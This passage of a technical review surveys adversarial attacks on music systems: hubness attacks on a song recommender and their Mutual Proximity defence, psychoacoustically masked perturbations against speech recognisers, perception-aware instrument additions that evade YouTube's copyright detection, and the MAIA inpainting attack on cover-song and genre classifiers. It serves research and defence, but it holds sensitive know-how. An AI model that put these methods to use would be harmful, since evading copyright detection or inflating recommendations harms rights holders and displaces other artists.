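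These figures apply to one dishonest artist at a time, because Prinz and colleagues compared each altered song with an otherwise clean catalogue. The 6,381 songs could not all be hubs at once. At 48.5 lists each, they would need about 309,000 places, but the 15,750 lists of five songs have only 78,750. If many artists used the attack, they would mostly compete with each other.

According to the article's abstract, the attack boosts play counts, but the experiment measured how often songs appeared in recommendation lists. Listeners might skip a hub because it may not sound like the songs it appears beside, so plays could rise less than recommendations.

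### Whether attacks on music matter for security

In 2020, Prinz and Flexer wrote that adversarial attacks "typically do not pose a security threat" in MIR, and presented them as a way to check what a system has learned. In 2021, they and Widmer wrote that this was a common view and made the subject seem unimportant, and they offered the recommender attack as a reason to reconsider that view.

Their case is good for a site like Soundpark. Users can upload the altered file themselves, the same advantage that Saadatpanah and colleagues had noted for copyright systems. The white-box assumption is also realistic, because the recommender's design is public, it has no trained parameters to steal, and anyone could download the songs. The attack harms other artists, because a song that gains a place in a list displaces another.

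Large streaming services differ from Soundpark in that their catalogues are far bigger, outsiders do not know their models, and many also use listening histories. Prinz and colleagues suggest that an attacker could query such a recommender, note which songs it suggests most often and alter a song to bring it closer to those, though they did not try this. Soundpark's recommender has been offline since early 2021, when browsers stopped supporting the Flash software it needed.

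Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, provide stronger evidence for modern systems. They note that platforms such as Spotify constantly fight people who try to inflate the number of streams, so attackers have a motive. They also criticise the Soundpark attack because it needs existing hubs and, in their view, does not work with neural embeddings. They are right that it needs existing hubs, but their claim about neural embeddings is less certain, since a neural embedding can provide the distance with a gradient that the attack requires.

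Their own attack needs no hub. It applies to systems that represent text and audio in the same embedding space, so that a user can type a description and get matching recordings. The attacker collects about 100 sample queries, averages their embeddings and uses PGD to move a recording towards that average:

$$c = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{\theta(q)}{\lVert \theta(q) \rVert}, \qquad \text{maximise } \cos\big(\theta(x+\delta),\, c\big) \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

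Here $Q$ is the set of queries and $\theta$ maps a text or a recording to its embedding. On a collection of 816 captioned sound clips, one altered clip ranked first for 52% of the queries with one model and 58% with another. The collection is small and consists of general sounds, so the figures may not hold for a music catalogue.

The attack works partly because correct matches between text and other media are not very close. In one model, the average similarity between an image and its own caption was 0.31, while an image moved towards the average query had a similarity of 0.39 to captions in general. Image-to-image search was much harder to attack. The same model ranked the altered image first for only 5.5% of image queries, although it was in the top ten for 88%. If the same is true of music, searching by description would be more vulnerable than the song-to-song recommendations that Prinz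 and colleagues attacked.

An outsider must also guess what kind of model a service uses. Zhang and colleagues computed images on three models and tried them on a fourth. The image ranked first for about 76% of queries when one of the three models was closely related to the target, and for at most 0.2% when none was. Many services build on a few public models, so the guess may not be difficult, but these results don't show how well a transfer attack would work against a service that trained its own model.

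### Mutual Proximity as a defence

To defend the Soundpark recommender, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2022), in *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks*, changed the distances it computes between songs using Mutual Proximity, which Schnitzer and colleagues had introduced ten years earlier to make recommendations fairer. Adversarial training cannot protect this recommender because it has no parameters to train.

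The method exploits an imbalance. A hub is among the nearest neighbours of many songs, but only a few songs can be among the nearest neighbours of the hub. Mutual Proximity treats two songs as close only if each is close to the other by its own standards. With $n$ songs and a distance $d$, it is

$$\mathrm{MP}(d_{x,t}) = \frac{\big|\{j : d_{x,j} > d_{x,t}\} \cap \{j : d_{t,j} > d_{t,x}\}\big|}{n}.$$

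The numerator counts the songs that are further from $x$ than $t$ is and further from $t$ than $x$ is. The recommender then uses $1 - \mathrm{MP}$ as the new distance.

Take an invented catalogue of eight songs, in which H is a hub:

| Distance from | to A | to B | to H | to C and D | to E, F and G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| B | 10 | – | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| H | 8 | 9 | – | 6 | 7 |

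By the original distances, H is the nearest neighbour of A. Six songs are further from A than H is, but only B is also further from H than A is, so the Mutual Proximity of A and H is 1/8 and their new distance is 0.875. Five songs (C to G) are further from both A and B than A and B are from each other. The Mutual Proximity of A and B is therefore 5/8 and their new distance is 0.375, which makes B the nearest neighbour of A.

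Hoedt and colleagues applied this defence to 5,000 Soundpark songs. Before it was applied, 1,663 songs never appeared in a recommendation list, and the most frequent song appeared in 393. Afterwards, only 408 songs never appeared, and the most frequent appeared in 35. The number of hubs, now defined as songs in at least 25 lists, fell from 202 to 3. A measure of retrieval accuracy rose from 43.7% to 47.7%, so the defence did not make ordinary recommendations worse.

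They then attacked the defended recommender in three ways. All three attacks used some knowledge of the defence, since each continued until the song was a hub by the new distances. The first still minimised the KL divergence to a hub. The other two minimised the new distance instead, and the last ignored the size of the perturbation.

| Recommender | What the attacker minimised | Songs made into hubs | Average SNR |
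|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | KL divergence and perturbation size | 44.1% | 39.0 dB |
| Defended | KL divergence and perturbation size | 2.5% | 28.3 dB |
| Defended | New distance and perturbation size | 0.4% | 42.9 dB |
| Defended | New distance only | 5.7% | 20.4 dB |

Attacks rarely succeeded against the defence, which also made the perturbation louder in the two attacks that succeeded more often. At 28.3 dB, the noise has more than three times its amplitude on the undefended system. Hoedt and colleagues describe changes between 20 and 40 dB as noticeable compared with the original, though the song remains essentially the same.

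One result suggests that the informed attacks were weaker than they could have been. When both attackers kept the perturbation small, the one who knew more about the defence succeeded on only 0.4% of the songs, compared with 2.5% for the other. The likely reason is how Hoedt and colleagues adapted the new distance for a gradient attack. Counting songs gives no gradient, so they replaced each test of whether $u$ is greater than zero with $\max(\tanh u, 0)$. This function is zero for every negative $u$ and almost flat once $u$ exceeds about 2. If a song starts far from its target, the gradient may therefore be too small to guide the search, which then fails even if a suitable perturbation exists.

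An attacker could also try to maximize the number of recommendation lists a song appears in, instead of its closeness to one hub. Nobody has tried this, so 5.7% is the best result so far, not an upper limit. The success rate also counts only songs that reach 25 lists, so a song that went from none to 20 would count as a failure even though its artist might benefit.

Mutual Proximity can also repair recommendations after an attack. Hoedt and colleagues applied it to each of the 2,206 songs that had become hubs on the undefended system, and 2,193 became ordinary songs again. The attacker in this test did not know about the defence. The computation needed for exact Mutual Proximity grows with the square of the catalogue size, but faster approximations exist.

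The method can work only against attacks that exploit hubs. An artist who wants a song to appear beside one particular hit does not need to make it a hub. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in a different defence, which lowers the scores of items that come up too often for a bank of sample queries. In a test that used text queries to search for images, the defence reduced the share of queries for which a general-purpose hub came first from 85% to zero. Hubs aimed at a group of related queries still came first for 95% of those queries, compared with 100% without the defence.

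## 2022: Attacks fitted to human hearing

Most attacks on music systems limit the size of the perturbation, although size is a poor guide to how the altered music sounds. In *Perception-Aware Attack*, Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022) replaced the size limit with a prediction of how listeners would rate the altered music, and used the resulting attack to evade YouTube's copyright detection. Researchers attacking speech recognisers had already tried a different approach, hiding the perturbation under louder sounds.

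### Why a small change can be easy to hear

The ear is more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. In silence, the quietest 100-hertz tone a typical listener can hear is more than 20 dB stronger than the quietest audible 3,000-hertz tone, which means at least ten times the amplitude. The usual distance measures treat the two frequencies alike.

Auditory masking also affects what people hear. For example, a 1,000 hertz tone at 60 dB raises the hearing threshold for nearby frequencies to a level called the masking threshold (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*).

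Suppose a song has a dense chorus and a verse with only a bass guitar, and an attacker adds one second of noise around 1,100 hertz at 35 dB. The numbers are invented but realistic. In the chorus, guitars and voices near that frequency reach 70 dB and raise the hearing threshold to 50 dB. The noise is 15 dB below the threshold, so nobody hears it. The verse has almost no sound near 1,100 hertz, so the threshold stays at about 5 dB, its level in silence. There the same noise is 30 dB above the threshold and easy to hear. The noise's energy and the song's SNR are the same in both cases.

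The size of a perturbation can also overstate how much a listener hears the music change. Duan and colleagues point out that an attacker could add a perturbation identical to the music. The SNR would be 0 dB, which suggests severe noise, but a listener would hear the same song, only louder.

Their listening test supports the point. Listeners' ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.39 with the $L_2$ distance, 0.09 with $L_\infty$ and 0.01 with SNR. This correlation is 1 when two measures always rise together, −1 when one always falls as the other rises, and 0 when they are unrelated. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test that also found only a weak relationship between SNR and ratings.

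### Hiding the perturbation under louder sounds

MP3 compression makes files smaller by discarding sound that the rest of the recording masks. Schönherr and colleagues used the same hearing thresholds to decide where to add sound in an attack on Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser. At each step of the gradient attack, they scaled down the change at any moment and frequency where the perturbation was close to the threshold.

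The restriction made the attack less reliable. In one set of tests, Kaldi got 1.4% of the words in the hidden command wrong when the attack ignored the thresholds. With the thresholds, it got 36% wrong, even though the attack could exceed them by up to 20 dB and the researchers had improved its timing. But in a test with 27 listeners, recordings made with the thresholds received higher ratings for sound quality than those made without, though listeners usually still preferred the original.

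Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, made the threshold part of the attack's objective. For each short window of audio, they computed a penalty

$$\ell_\theta(x,\delta) = \frac{1}{1025}\sum_{k=0}^{1024}\max\big(p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\big),$$

where $p_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's level at frequency $k$ in decibels and $\theta_x(k)$ is the masking threshold of the original recording. A frequency where the perturbation is 5 dB too strong adds 5 to the sum. One where it is below the threshold adds nothing, however strong the perturbation is in absolute terms.

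Qin and colleagues found it difficult to satisfy this condition from the start, so they attacked in two stages. They first looked for a small perturbation that produced the desired transcript, as Carlini and Wagner had done. They then removed the size limit and minimised the recogniser's loss plus $\alpha$ times the penalty. They increased $\alpha$ while the recogniser still produced the desired transcript and reduced it when the attack kept failing. The attack produced the chosen sentence for all 1,000 test recordings.

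They recruited 80 people online and tested how well they could hear the changes. The table compares the new attack with Carlini and Wagner's.

| Listeners' answer | Unaltered speech | Masked perturbation | Carlini and Wagner's perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip: "it contains noise" | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Clip paired with the original: "they are identical" | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, so people who heard only one clip could not reliably detect the attack. Listeners did slightly better when they heard both versions and had to choose the more natural one, picking the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

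This result applies to files that go straight to the recogniser. When Qin and colleagues made the perturbations strong enough to survive simulated room echoes, 83% of listeners heard noise in the altered clips, compared with 6% for clean ones.

Attackers still use masking. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) applies it to software that removes noise from speech. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) applies it to detectors of AI-generated singing and confines the perturbation to frequency bands where the recording has a lot of energy.

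### What carries over to music

Music offers more places to hide a perturbation than speech does. At the same settings, Schönherr and colleagues' attack left less noise above the hearing threshold in music than in speech, and they recommended hiding commands in music or birdsong. But their target was a speech recogniser, which was not designed to analyse music, so the attack could leave the loudest parts unchanged.

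A perturbation that stays below the masking threshold will tend to leave a fingerprint's strongest peaks where they are, which makes it hard to attack a fingerprint this way. In Qin and colleagues' calculation, the sounds that mask others are local peaks in the spectrum, and a Shazam-like fingerprint consists of much the same peaks. In the earlier example from the attack on copyright systems, the attacker had to lower a peak from a strength of 10 to 6. That takes a perturbation with a strength of at least 4, which is only 8 dB below the peak and probably too strong for the peak to mask.

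Networks that take decibel-scaled spectrograms may be easier to attack, because they are very sensitive to faint sounds in quiet bands, and a loud note at a neighbouring frequency can mask those sounds from listeners.

Compression can also disrupt these attacks, because it discards the kind of sound that makes up a masked perturbation. When Schönherr and colleagues converted their attacked files to MP3, Kaldi no longer transcribed the hidden command correctly, but it did not recover the original words either. A music platform that compresses uploads before analysing them could weaken a masked attack in the same way.

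People also listen to speech and music differently. Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people to transcribe original and attacked speech, and the listeners made about the same number of mistakes with each. This shows that the words remained intelligible, but someone who can follow every word of a song may still dislike how it sounds.

### Predicting how listeners will rate a change

Duan and colleagues treated listeners as a black box and fitted a model to their answers. They made an altered version of each of 60 five-second clips from eight genres. Some versions had bursts of noise, at SNRs between 0 and 15 dB, that covered less than half the clip. Others had extra notes with random pitches and lengths, played by various instruments.

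Thirty-five student volunteers aged 20 to 35 compared each altered clip with its original, using identical earphones and listening as often as they liked. They rated the difference from 0 to 5, where 0 to 1 meant the noise was imperceptible, 2 to 3 meant it was noticeable but slight, and 4 to 5 meant the clip was very noisy.

The researchers then used four numbers to describe how the clips in each pair differed in pitch, rhythm, timbre and loudness. Timbre is the mixture of harmonics that makes a violin and a flute sound different on the same note. To compute them, software cut both clips into short frames, measured each feature in every frame and aligned the two sequences so that a slight delay would not count as a large change.

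With $r$ as the average rating and $d_p$, $d_r$, $d_t$ and $d_l$ as the four differences, they looked for the model $M$ with the smallest mean squared error:

$$M^* = \arg\min_M \; \mathbb{E}\big[(r - M(d_p, d_r, d_t, d_l))^2\big]$$

A random forest was the most accurate of the five types of model Duan and colleagues tried, with an error of 0.154, or a typical miss of about 0.4 points on the five-point scale. Linear regression had an error of 1.24, or about 1.1 points. They call the forest's prediction the quantified deviation, or qDev.

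The random forest's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the ratings, but this may overstate its accuracy. The paper describes the error of 0.154 as a test result in one place and a training result in another, and a random forest can fit 60 examples closely but predict new ones less accurately. On the clips in the later experiments, the error was 0.41 for listeners from the original group and 0.58 for new ones.

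Loudness was the most important feature. Leaving it out more than doubled the error, to 0.354, while leaving out any other feature raised it to at most 0.189. The size of a change therefore affects what people hear, even though size alone predicts their ratings poorly.

### Adding instruments instead of noise

The model does not provide a usable gradient, so Duan and colleagues restricted the search to one kind of change they expected listeners to accept. They added quiet tracks in which other instruments play the notes already in the song. This adds harmonics, which create new peaks that a fingerprint can include, but it hardly affects pitch or rhythm.

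In one comparison, an added instrument changed loudness and timbre more than random noise did, but its predicted deviation was lower (2.23, compared with 3.86 for the noise). An attacker who minimised loudness would have chosen the noise.

The notes came from MIDI files, which list the notes of a piece and are available online for many popular songs. If $s_1, \dots, s_K$ are the new tracks and $w_1, \dots, w_K$ their volumes, the attack is

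$$\text{minimise } \mathrm{qDev}\Big(x,\; x+\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k\Big) \quad \text{while the detector finds no match and } \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = \epsilon.$$

Each instrument must also be able to play the song's whole range of pitches. The attacker divides the total volume $\epsilon$ into ten equal parts and tries every way of sharing them among the instruments. Duan and colleagues used seven instruments, which gives 8,008 combinations. They also cut each clip into six segments at the points where its timbre changed most and chose the instruments separately for each segment.

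Uploading thousands of variants of every segment to YouTube was impractical, so the researchers built a substitute detector from Wang's published fingerprinting method. For each genre, they uploaded versions of one song with added instruments at increasing volume, then set the substitute's matching threshold so that its decisions agreed with YouTube's. Finally, they ran a transfer attack, testing music crafted against the substitute on YouTube itself.

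### Results against YouTube

The songs were 32 hits from eight genres. For comparison, Duan and colleagues ran Saadatpanah and colleagues' attack with its original code, and also refined its perturbations with Qin and colleagues' masking method. The table shows the predicted deviation at which each attack evaded YouTube on 20% and 80% of thirty-second clips. The last two columns show average ratings from 14 of the original volunteers and from 15 new students for short classical clips altered just enough to evade YouTube.

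| Attack | Predicted deviation, 20% success | Predicted deviation, 80% success | Rating, original volunteers | Rating, new students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added instruments | 1.64 | 2.53 | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Saadatpanah and colleagues, with masking | 2.30 | 3.60 | 2.59 | 2.56 |
| Saadatpanah and colleagues | 2.70 | almost 4 | 3.15 | 2.91 |
| Random noise | – | almost 5 | 3.40 | 3.12 |

The predicted deviations favour the new attack because it is the only one designed to minimise them. The ratings are a fairer comparison, and they also favour the new attack in every genre. Masking improved the older attack but left it audible, as expected if an attack on a fingerprint has to disturb the loudest sounds.

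Classical music was among the easiest genres to alter. Listeners rated rock clips with added instruments 2.04 and 2.60, meaning they noticed slight noise. The paper gives the number of thirty-second clips as 160 in one place and 240 in another.

In a separate test, Duan and colleagues altered clips by randomly changing pitch, rhythm or timbre. At a predicted deviation of 2.5, timbre changes evaded YouTube on 31% of 64 clips, pitch changes on 20% and rhythm changes on 16%. This supports their choice of timbre, though a careful search over pitch or rhythm might do better than random changes.

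People rarely hear an altered song beside the original, so the researchers also played sixteen 30-second clips on their own. They asked listeners who did not know a song whether anything in it sounded abnormal. About 81% of answers from the original volunteers and 70% from the new students were "no" or "not sure". The paper reports no answers for unaltered clips, so it is unclear how often these listeners would have called ordinary music abnormal.

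Duan and colleagues reported the weakness to Google. Google first classified it as an abuse risk and then decided not to track it as a security bug, noting that copyright owners can ask YouTube to remove a video.

### Three standards of similarity

Researchers often describe a perturbation as imperceptible or minor without specifying what they mean. The description can mean that listeners cannot hear the change, that they hear it but the music still sounds natural, or that they can still recognise the music, and each of these claims needs a different listening test.

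To show that a change is inaudible, researchers have to play the original and altered versions together and include some identical pairs as a control. Qin and colleagues' attack on speech comes closest to meeting this standard. It passed when people heard one clip at a time and narrowly failed when they could compare the two versions. No attack on a music system described so far has done as well in such a test, and the four listeners in Koerich and colleagues' study noticed a difference in every pair.

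A listening test is better evidence that altered music sounds natural if listeners don't hear the original and some of the clips are unaltered. When Duan and colleagues tested their attack on R&B, no listeners unfamiliar with the songs reported anything abnormal, but the result is based on 18 answers and the test included no unaltered clips.

A perturbed song should count as recognisable if listeners can still name it or its genre. The audible perturbations that defeated Content ID in 2019 meet this standard, but only according to the researchers themselves.

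An altered song may sound natural but no longer be recognisable, for example if an attacker replaces its chorus with a different one. Duan and colleagues avoided this by keeping the original notes.

How noticeable the change can be depends on the attacker's aim. An artist who alters a new song to get more recommendations only needs it to sound natural, because nobody else has the original to compare it with. A researcher testing whether a classifier has learned to recognize genre can accept audible noise if people would still give the music the same label.

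Duan and colleagues' rating scale does not distinguish between noticing a change and hearing noise. Its labels all describe noise, so a listener who clearly hears an added trumpet but no hiss might still give a low rating. The researchers found that trumpets tended to stand out.

### Whether other listeners would agree

*MAIA* objects that an attack based on subjective ratings may not generalise. Duan and colleagues had partly anticipated this by recruiting the 15 new students. The model's typical error was about 0.76 points for them and 0.64 for the original volunteers, so it predicted the new students' ratings nearly as well. But they were also in their twenties and early thirties, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that musicians or older people might judge the music differently.

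The choice of training clips may matter more than the choice of listeners. When Duan and colleagues trained the model without the noisy clips, using only those with added notes, its typical error for the original volunteers rose from 0.64 to 1.4 points. A model fitted to noise and added notes may therefore fail on a kind of change its listeners never rated, such as a rewritten passage.

Masking thresholds have the same problem, because they also come from experiments with particular listeners. Liu and colleagues criticise attacks based on these thresholds for using fixed settings that adapt poorly to different listeners and recordings.

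## 2025: Attacks that rewrite short passages of a song

MAIA, short for Music Adversarial Inpainting Attack, replaces a few short passages of a song with newly generated music, whereas Duan and colleagues kept every note and added instruments. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University presented *MAIA* in 2025 at ISMIR, the field's main conference. They tested it on a genre classifier and on a cover song identification system, which none of the attacks described so far had targeted.

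### How cover song systems recognise a composition

Yesiler and colleagues describe how systems of the 2000s coped with changes of key and tempo. These systems reduced each recording to a series of pitch class profiles, which measure the strength of each of the twelve notes of the octave at each moment. Some systems handled changes of key by comparing the recordings in all twelve keys. To handle changes of tempo, they searched for the alignment that made the two series most alike. The method was accurate but too slow for large catalogues, because the search time grows with the square of the recordings' length and the system had to repeat the search for every track.

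Neural networks do most of the computation in advance. *ByteCover* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2020) turns a whole track into a single embedding of 2,048 numbers. Its input is a constant-Q transform, a kind of spectrogram with one row per semitone. A song played two semitones higher therefore produces the same pattern two rows further up. Convolutional filters respond to a pattern wherever it occurs, which helps the network to recognise a melody in any key. ByteCover also averages every 100 columns into one that covers about 2.3 seconds, so small differences in timing disappear.

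In most of the network's blocks, half the channels use instance normalisation. This subtracts a channel's average over the recording and divides by the channel's spread, which removes qualities that stay the same throughout the recording, such as a bright sound. Adding it raised ByteCover's score on the main test set from 0.683 to 0.734.

The training data, SHS100K, contains 108,523 recordings of 8,858 songs, or about twelve versions of each. Training combines two objectives. One treats every song as a class and rewards the network for assigning all versions of the song to it. The other is the triplet loss:

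$$L = \max(0,\; d_p - d_n + 0.3)$$

Here $d_p$ is the distance between the embeddings of two versions of the same song, and $d_n$ is the distance to the embedding of a different song. If the two versions are 0.6 apart and the other song is 0.7 away, the loss is 0.2, and training moves the embeddings of the two versions closer together and the other song's embedding further away. Once the other song is at least 0.3 further away than the matching version, the loss is zero and these three recordings have no effect on training.

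To answer a query, the system ranks the catalogue by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Researchers score the ranking by mean average precision (mAP). Suppose a query has three other versions in the catalogue, and the system ranks them first, second and fifth. The share of correct results down to each of these ranks is 1, 1 and 3/5, which averages 0.87. If an attack pushes the versions down to second, fourth and ninth, the shares are 1/2, 2/4 and 3/9, and the average falls to 0.44. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all queries. ByteCover reached an mAP of 0.836 on the test set of SHS100K.

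Using one embedding per track is a drawback when two versions match only in part. For example, a band may add a long introduction that appears in no other version. *CoverHunter* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares tracks in pieces. The team first trained a rough model on 15-second chunks and used it to find similar chunks in different versions of a song. For each pair, they noted the difference between the two chunks' positions, and they kept only the pairs with the most common difference, much as Shazam does to line up hashes. They then extended the aligned chunks to as much as 45 seconds and trained the final model on them.

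CoverHunter's network also uses attention, a mechanism that lets each moment of a recording influence how the network represents every other moment. A final attention stage gives more weight to moments that help identify the song. When searching, the system cuts the query and the catalogue tracks into 45-second chunks and compares two tracks by their closest pair of chunks. On SHS100K, it scored an mAP of 0.858 with 128 numbers per embedding and 0.875 with 256. A search through a million songs took about a third of a second.

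### What an attacker might exploit

Neither paper tests an attack, so what follows is inference from the designs.

These networks learn in training to ignore the differences between real versions of a song. Computed perturbations are not among those differences, and neither loss limits how far one can move an embedding. CoverHunter's developers added noise to the training music, some of it louder than the music itself, and changed the music's speed, pitch and volume. But these changes are random, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random changes gave image classifiers little protection against changes chosen to fool them.

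The attacker may also have a smaller gap to close than with a fingerprint. An exact copy of a recording starts as an almost perfect match, whereas a cover is already some distance from the original. If a cover is 0.30 from the original and 0.35 from the nearest unrelated song, the attacker only has to close a gap of 0.05 to rank the wrong song first.

The step that reduces a track to a fixed number of values could give a short passage a large influence. ByteCover uses a generalised mean,

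$$f = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where the $x_i$ are one channel's values across the track and the network learns $p$ in training. With $p = 1$ this is an ordinary average, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum. Take 100 values that all equal 1, and let an attacker raise one of them to 10. The ordinary average rises from 1 to 1.09, but with $p = 3$ the result rises to 2.2. CoverHunter's attention could have a similar effect if an attacker changes the moments to which it gives the most weight.

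CoverHunter compares two songs by their closest pair of chunks, which makes a song harder to hide. A three-minute track has four chunks, and one recognisable chunk is enough for a match, so the attacker has to spoil all four. An attacker who wants a false match needs only one chunk to resemble the wrong song. CoverHunter was also trained on spectrograms with random rectangles erased, so losing half a second in a few places should do little harm by itself. An attack that rewrites only short passages would have to choose them well or fill them with unusually misleading music.

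### How MAIA chooses the passages

The white-box version of the attack finds influential passages with Grad-CAM, a method developed to show which parts of an image led a network to its decision. A layer of the network produces many feature maps $F_k$, each of which shows where in the spectrogram some pattern occurs. For a class $c$, Grad-CAM computes how strongly the class score depends on each map, uses this as the map's weight $\alpha_k^c$, and adds the maps up:

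$$M_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c F_k\Big)$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, so only the places that support the class remain. The attacker then picks the passages with the highest values.

A genre classifier outputs class scores, but CoverHunter returns distances for a query. An attacker could instead apply Grad-CAM to the similarity between the query and another version. In describing MAIA's experiments, the researchers do not state which number they used, and it is unclear which layer they used. They name the layer that *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, a guide to Grad-CAM software, recommends for Swin Transformers, a family of image networks, but the papers that introduced the two targets describe other designs.

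The black-box version silences one chunk of the recording at a time and queries the model. The project page for *MAIA* defines the importance of a chunk $C_i$ as

$$I(C_i) = \frac{L(M(\tilde{x}_{-C_i}), y) - L(M(x), y)}{\text{duration}(C_i)},$$

where $\tilde{x}_{-C_i}$ is the recording without the chunk, $M$ is the model and $L$ is its loss for the correct answer $y$. The attack starts with long chunks and divides the important ones. As an invented example, let silencing five seconds of a song raise the loss by 1.0, which gives an importance of 0.2 per second. If silencing only half a second within that chunk raises the loss by 0.6, the shorter passage scores 1.2 per second and is the better target.

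The calculation requires the model's loss, so the attacker must see confidence scores or distances. A service that returns only song titles would not reveal enough. Silence is also an unusual input, and a network may respond differently to a sudden gap than to other music in the same place.

### How MAIA rewrites them

Inpainting means filling a gap in a recording with plausible sound. MAIA uses *GACELA* (Marafioti, Majdak and colleagues, 2020), a model built to repair damaged music. Separate parts of GACELA encode the music before and after the gap. A decoder uses both encodings to generate a spectrogram for the gap, and software then estimates the phases and converts the spectrogram to audio. During training, five other networks compared generated passages with real ones, each over a different span of time, and GACELA learned to produce passages that they could not distinguish from real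 ones.

GACELA also takes 128 random numbers as input, because many continuations could fit the same gap. Changing these numbers can, for example, alter a chord or make some notes louder. An attacker can therefore search for numbers whose passage fits the music but misleads the model under attack, without adding noise.

MAIA searches for such a passage by minimising

$$L = \lambda_{\text{rec}} L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_{\text{att}} L_{\text{attack}}.$$

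The first term keeps the new passage close to the original, the second is meant to mislead the model, and the two constants balance them. The white-box version follows the gradient. The black-box version uses an evolutionary search, which tries a batch of candidates, keeps those that work best and creates the next batch near them. Both versions stop when the model gives a wrong answer or the attack reaches its limit.

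As printed, however, the attack term has the wrong sign for an untargeted attack, so minimising it would make the model more certain of the correct label. This is probably a misprint, like the one in Kereliuk and colleagues' algorithm, because the models did become less accurate. But if the software contained the same mistake, the inpainting itself would have caused the loss of accuracy.

The attack may change very little of a recording. The demonstration on the project page uses a 30-second blues clip that the classifier labels as jazz after the attack. It marks three passages of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, which together make up 4% of the clip. Measured by signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the change would still look large. If the new passages are as loud as the old ones and unrelated to them, the SNR is about 11 dB, which is lower than in most of the attacks on genre classifiers, although a well-made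 passage may not sound like noise.

### Results

For cover song identification, the researchers attacked CoverHunter, which had a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.845 on the SHS100K dataset without an attack. They compared MAIA with two white-box attacks, PGD and C&W, and two black-box attacks, NES and ZOO, which estimate the gradient by querying the model with slightly different inputs. In a listening test, 100 people rated the changes from 1 (highly noticeable) to 5 (no perceived difference).

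| Attack | Access | Attack success rate | mAP after attack | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | white-box | 82.1% | 0.619 | 3.1 |
| C&W | white-box | 88.5% | 0.560 | 3.4 |
| MAIA | white-box | 92.8% | 0.488 | 4.0 |
| NES | black-box | 70.2% | 0.682 | 2.8 |
| ZOO | black-box | 74.9% | 0.639 | 3.0 |
| MAIA | black-box | 80.1% | 0.594 | 3.6 |

The genre classifier came from *Low-Resource Music Genre Classification with Cross-Modal Neural Model Reprogramming* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2022). They kept the parameters of a large network that other researchers had trained on images and everyday sounds, and trained only about 236,000 new ones, which transform the input so that the network's existing categories can stand for genres. This approach comes from research on adversarial attacks. MAIA reduced the classifier's accuracy on GTZAN from 0.828 to 0.466 in the white-box test and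 to 0.601 in the black-box test. Across both tasks, listeners rated MAIA's versions between 3.3 and 4.0.

In the reported results, MAIA does more damage than the other attacks and is harder to hear. The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the researchers limited all white-box attacks to 10 iterations, whereas Carlini and Wagner had run C&W for thousands. The limit may affect MAIA less because the first passage it generates can already differ greatly from the original.

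The black-box attacks were limited to 1,000 queries. In its basic form, ZOO uses two queries to estimate the effect of one input value, so it could have examined only 500 of the 661,500 samples in a thirty-second clip. SirenAttack could use more than 200 times as many queries. The results therefore show how well NES and ZOO work with few queries, which is a reasonable test if a service limits queries but a poor measure of the attacks' full strength.

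The researchers also do not give the size limit for PGD's perturbations. A smaller limit would probably have improved PGD's rating and lowered its success rate, so a single setting cannot show how the two attacks compare at equal audibility.

The experiments lack a control for the inpainting. If GACELA had filled the same passages without trying to mislead the model, the difference between the two results would have shown how much the attack term contributes. Filling randomly chosen passages would have shown whether Grad-CAM had found the important ones.

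### How audible the new passages are

An average rating of 4.0 means listeners noticed little difference. Showing that a change is inaudible also requires testing listeners on pairs of identical clips, which the published description does not mention.

GACELA's own listening test is a useful comparison because the model only had to produce plausible audio. Marafioti, Majdak and colleagues asked eight people who listened to at least four hours of music a week to find faults in short clips. The listeners reported a fault in 84.7% of the clips with a filled gap and in 15.6% of the unaltered clips. On a scale from 0 for no fault to 3 for an unacceptable one, filled gaps were rated 1.41 on average, between "not disturbing" and "mildly disturbing". These listeners were looking for faults, unlike most people who play a song, but they did not hear the original for comparison. A passage that must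 also mislead a classifier is probably at least as easy to notice.

GACELA's developers also trained a separate model for each kind of music and for each of three gap lengths, about 0.37, 0.74 and 1.49 seconds, and they write that a new kind of music or a new length takes hours of retraining. This matters for MAIA because GTZAN covers ten genres, and the passages in MAIA's demonstration have three different lengths, two of which match none of GACELA's. The MAIA researchers may have trained new models or adapted the old ones, but they mention neither in their account of the experiments.

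### Figures that do not fit together

The paper's table lists the white-box attack's success rates as 92.8% for cover songs and 93.5% for genre, but the text gives 93.5% and 94.5%. The project page also gives 92.8%. The differences are small and could be copying errors or figures left over from an earlier draft.

A larger problem is that the reported 93.5% success rate for the genre attack is inconsistent with the model's reported accuracy of 0.466 after the attack. The paper defines success as the share of test samples that the model misclassifies, so a 93.5% rate would leave an accuracy of 0.065, or about 0.054 if the rate covers only clips that the model labelled correctly before the attack. An accuracy of 0.466 means that the attack changed only about 44% of the correct labels. The black-box result has the same problem, since its stated success rate of 77.9% would leave an accuracy of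 about 0.2, but the paper reports 0.601.

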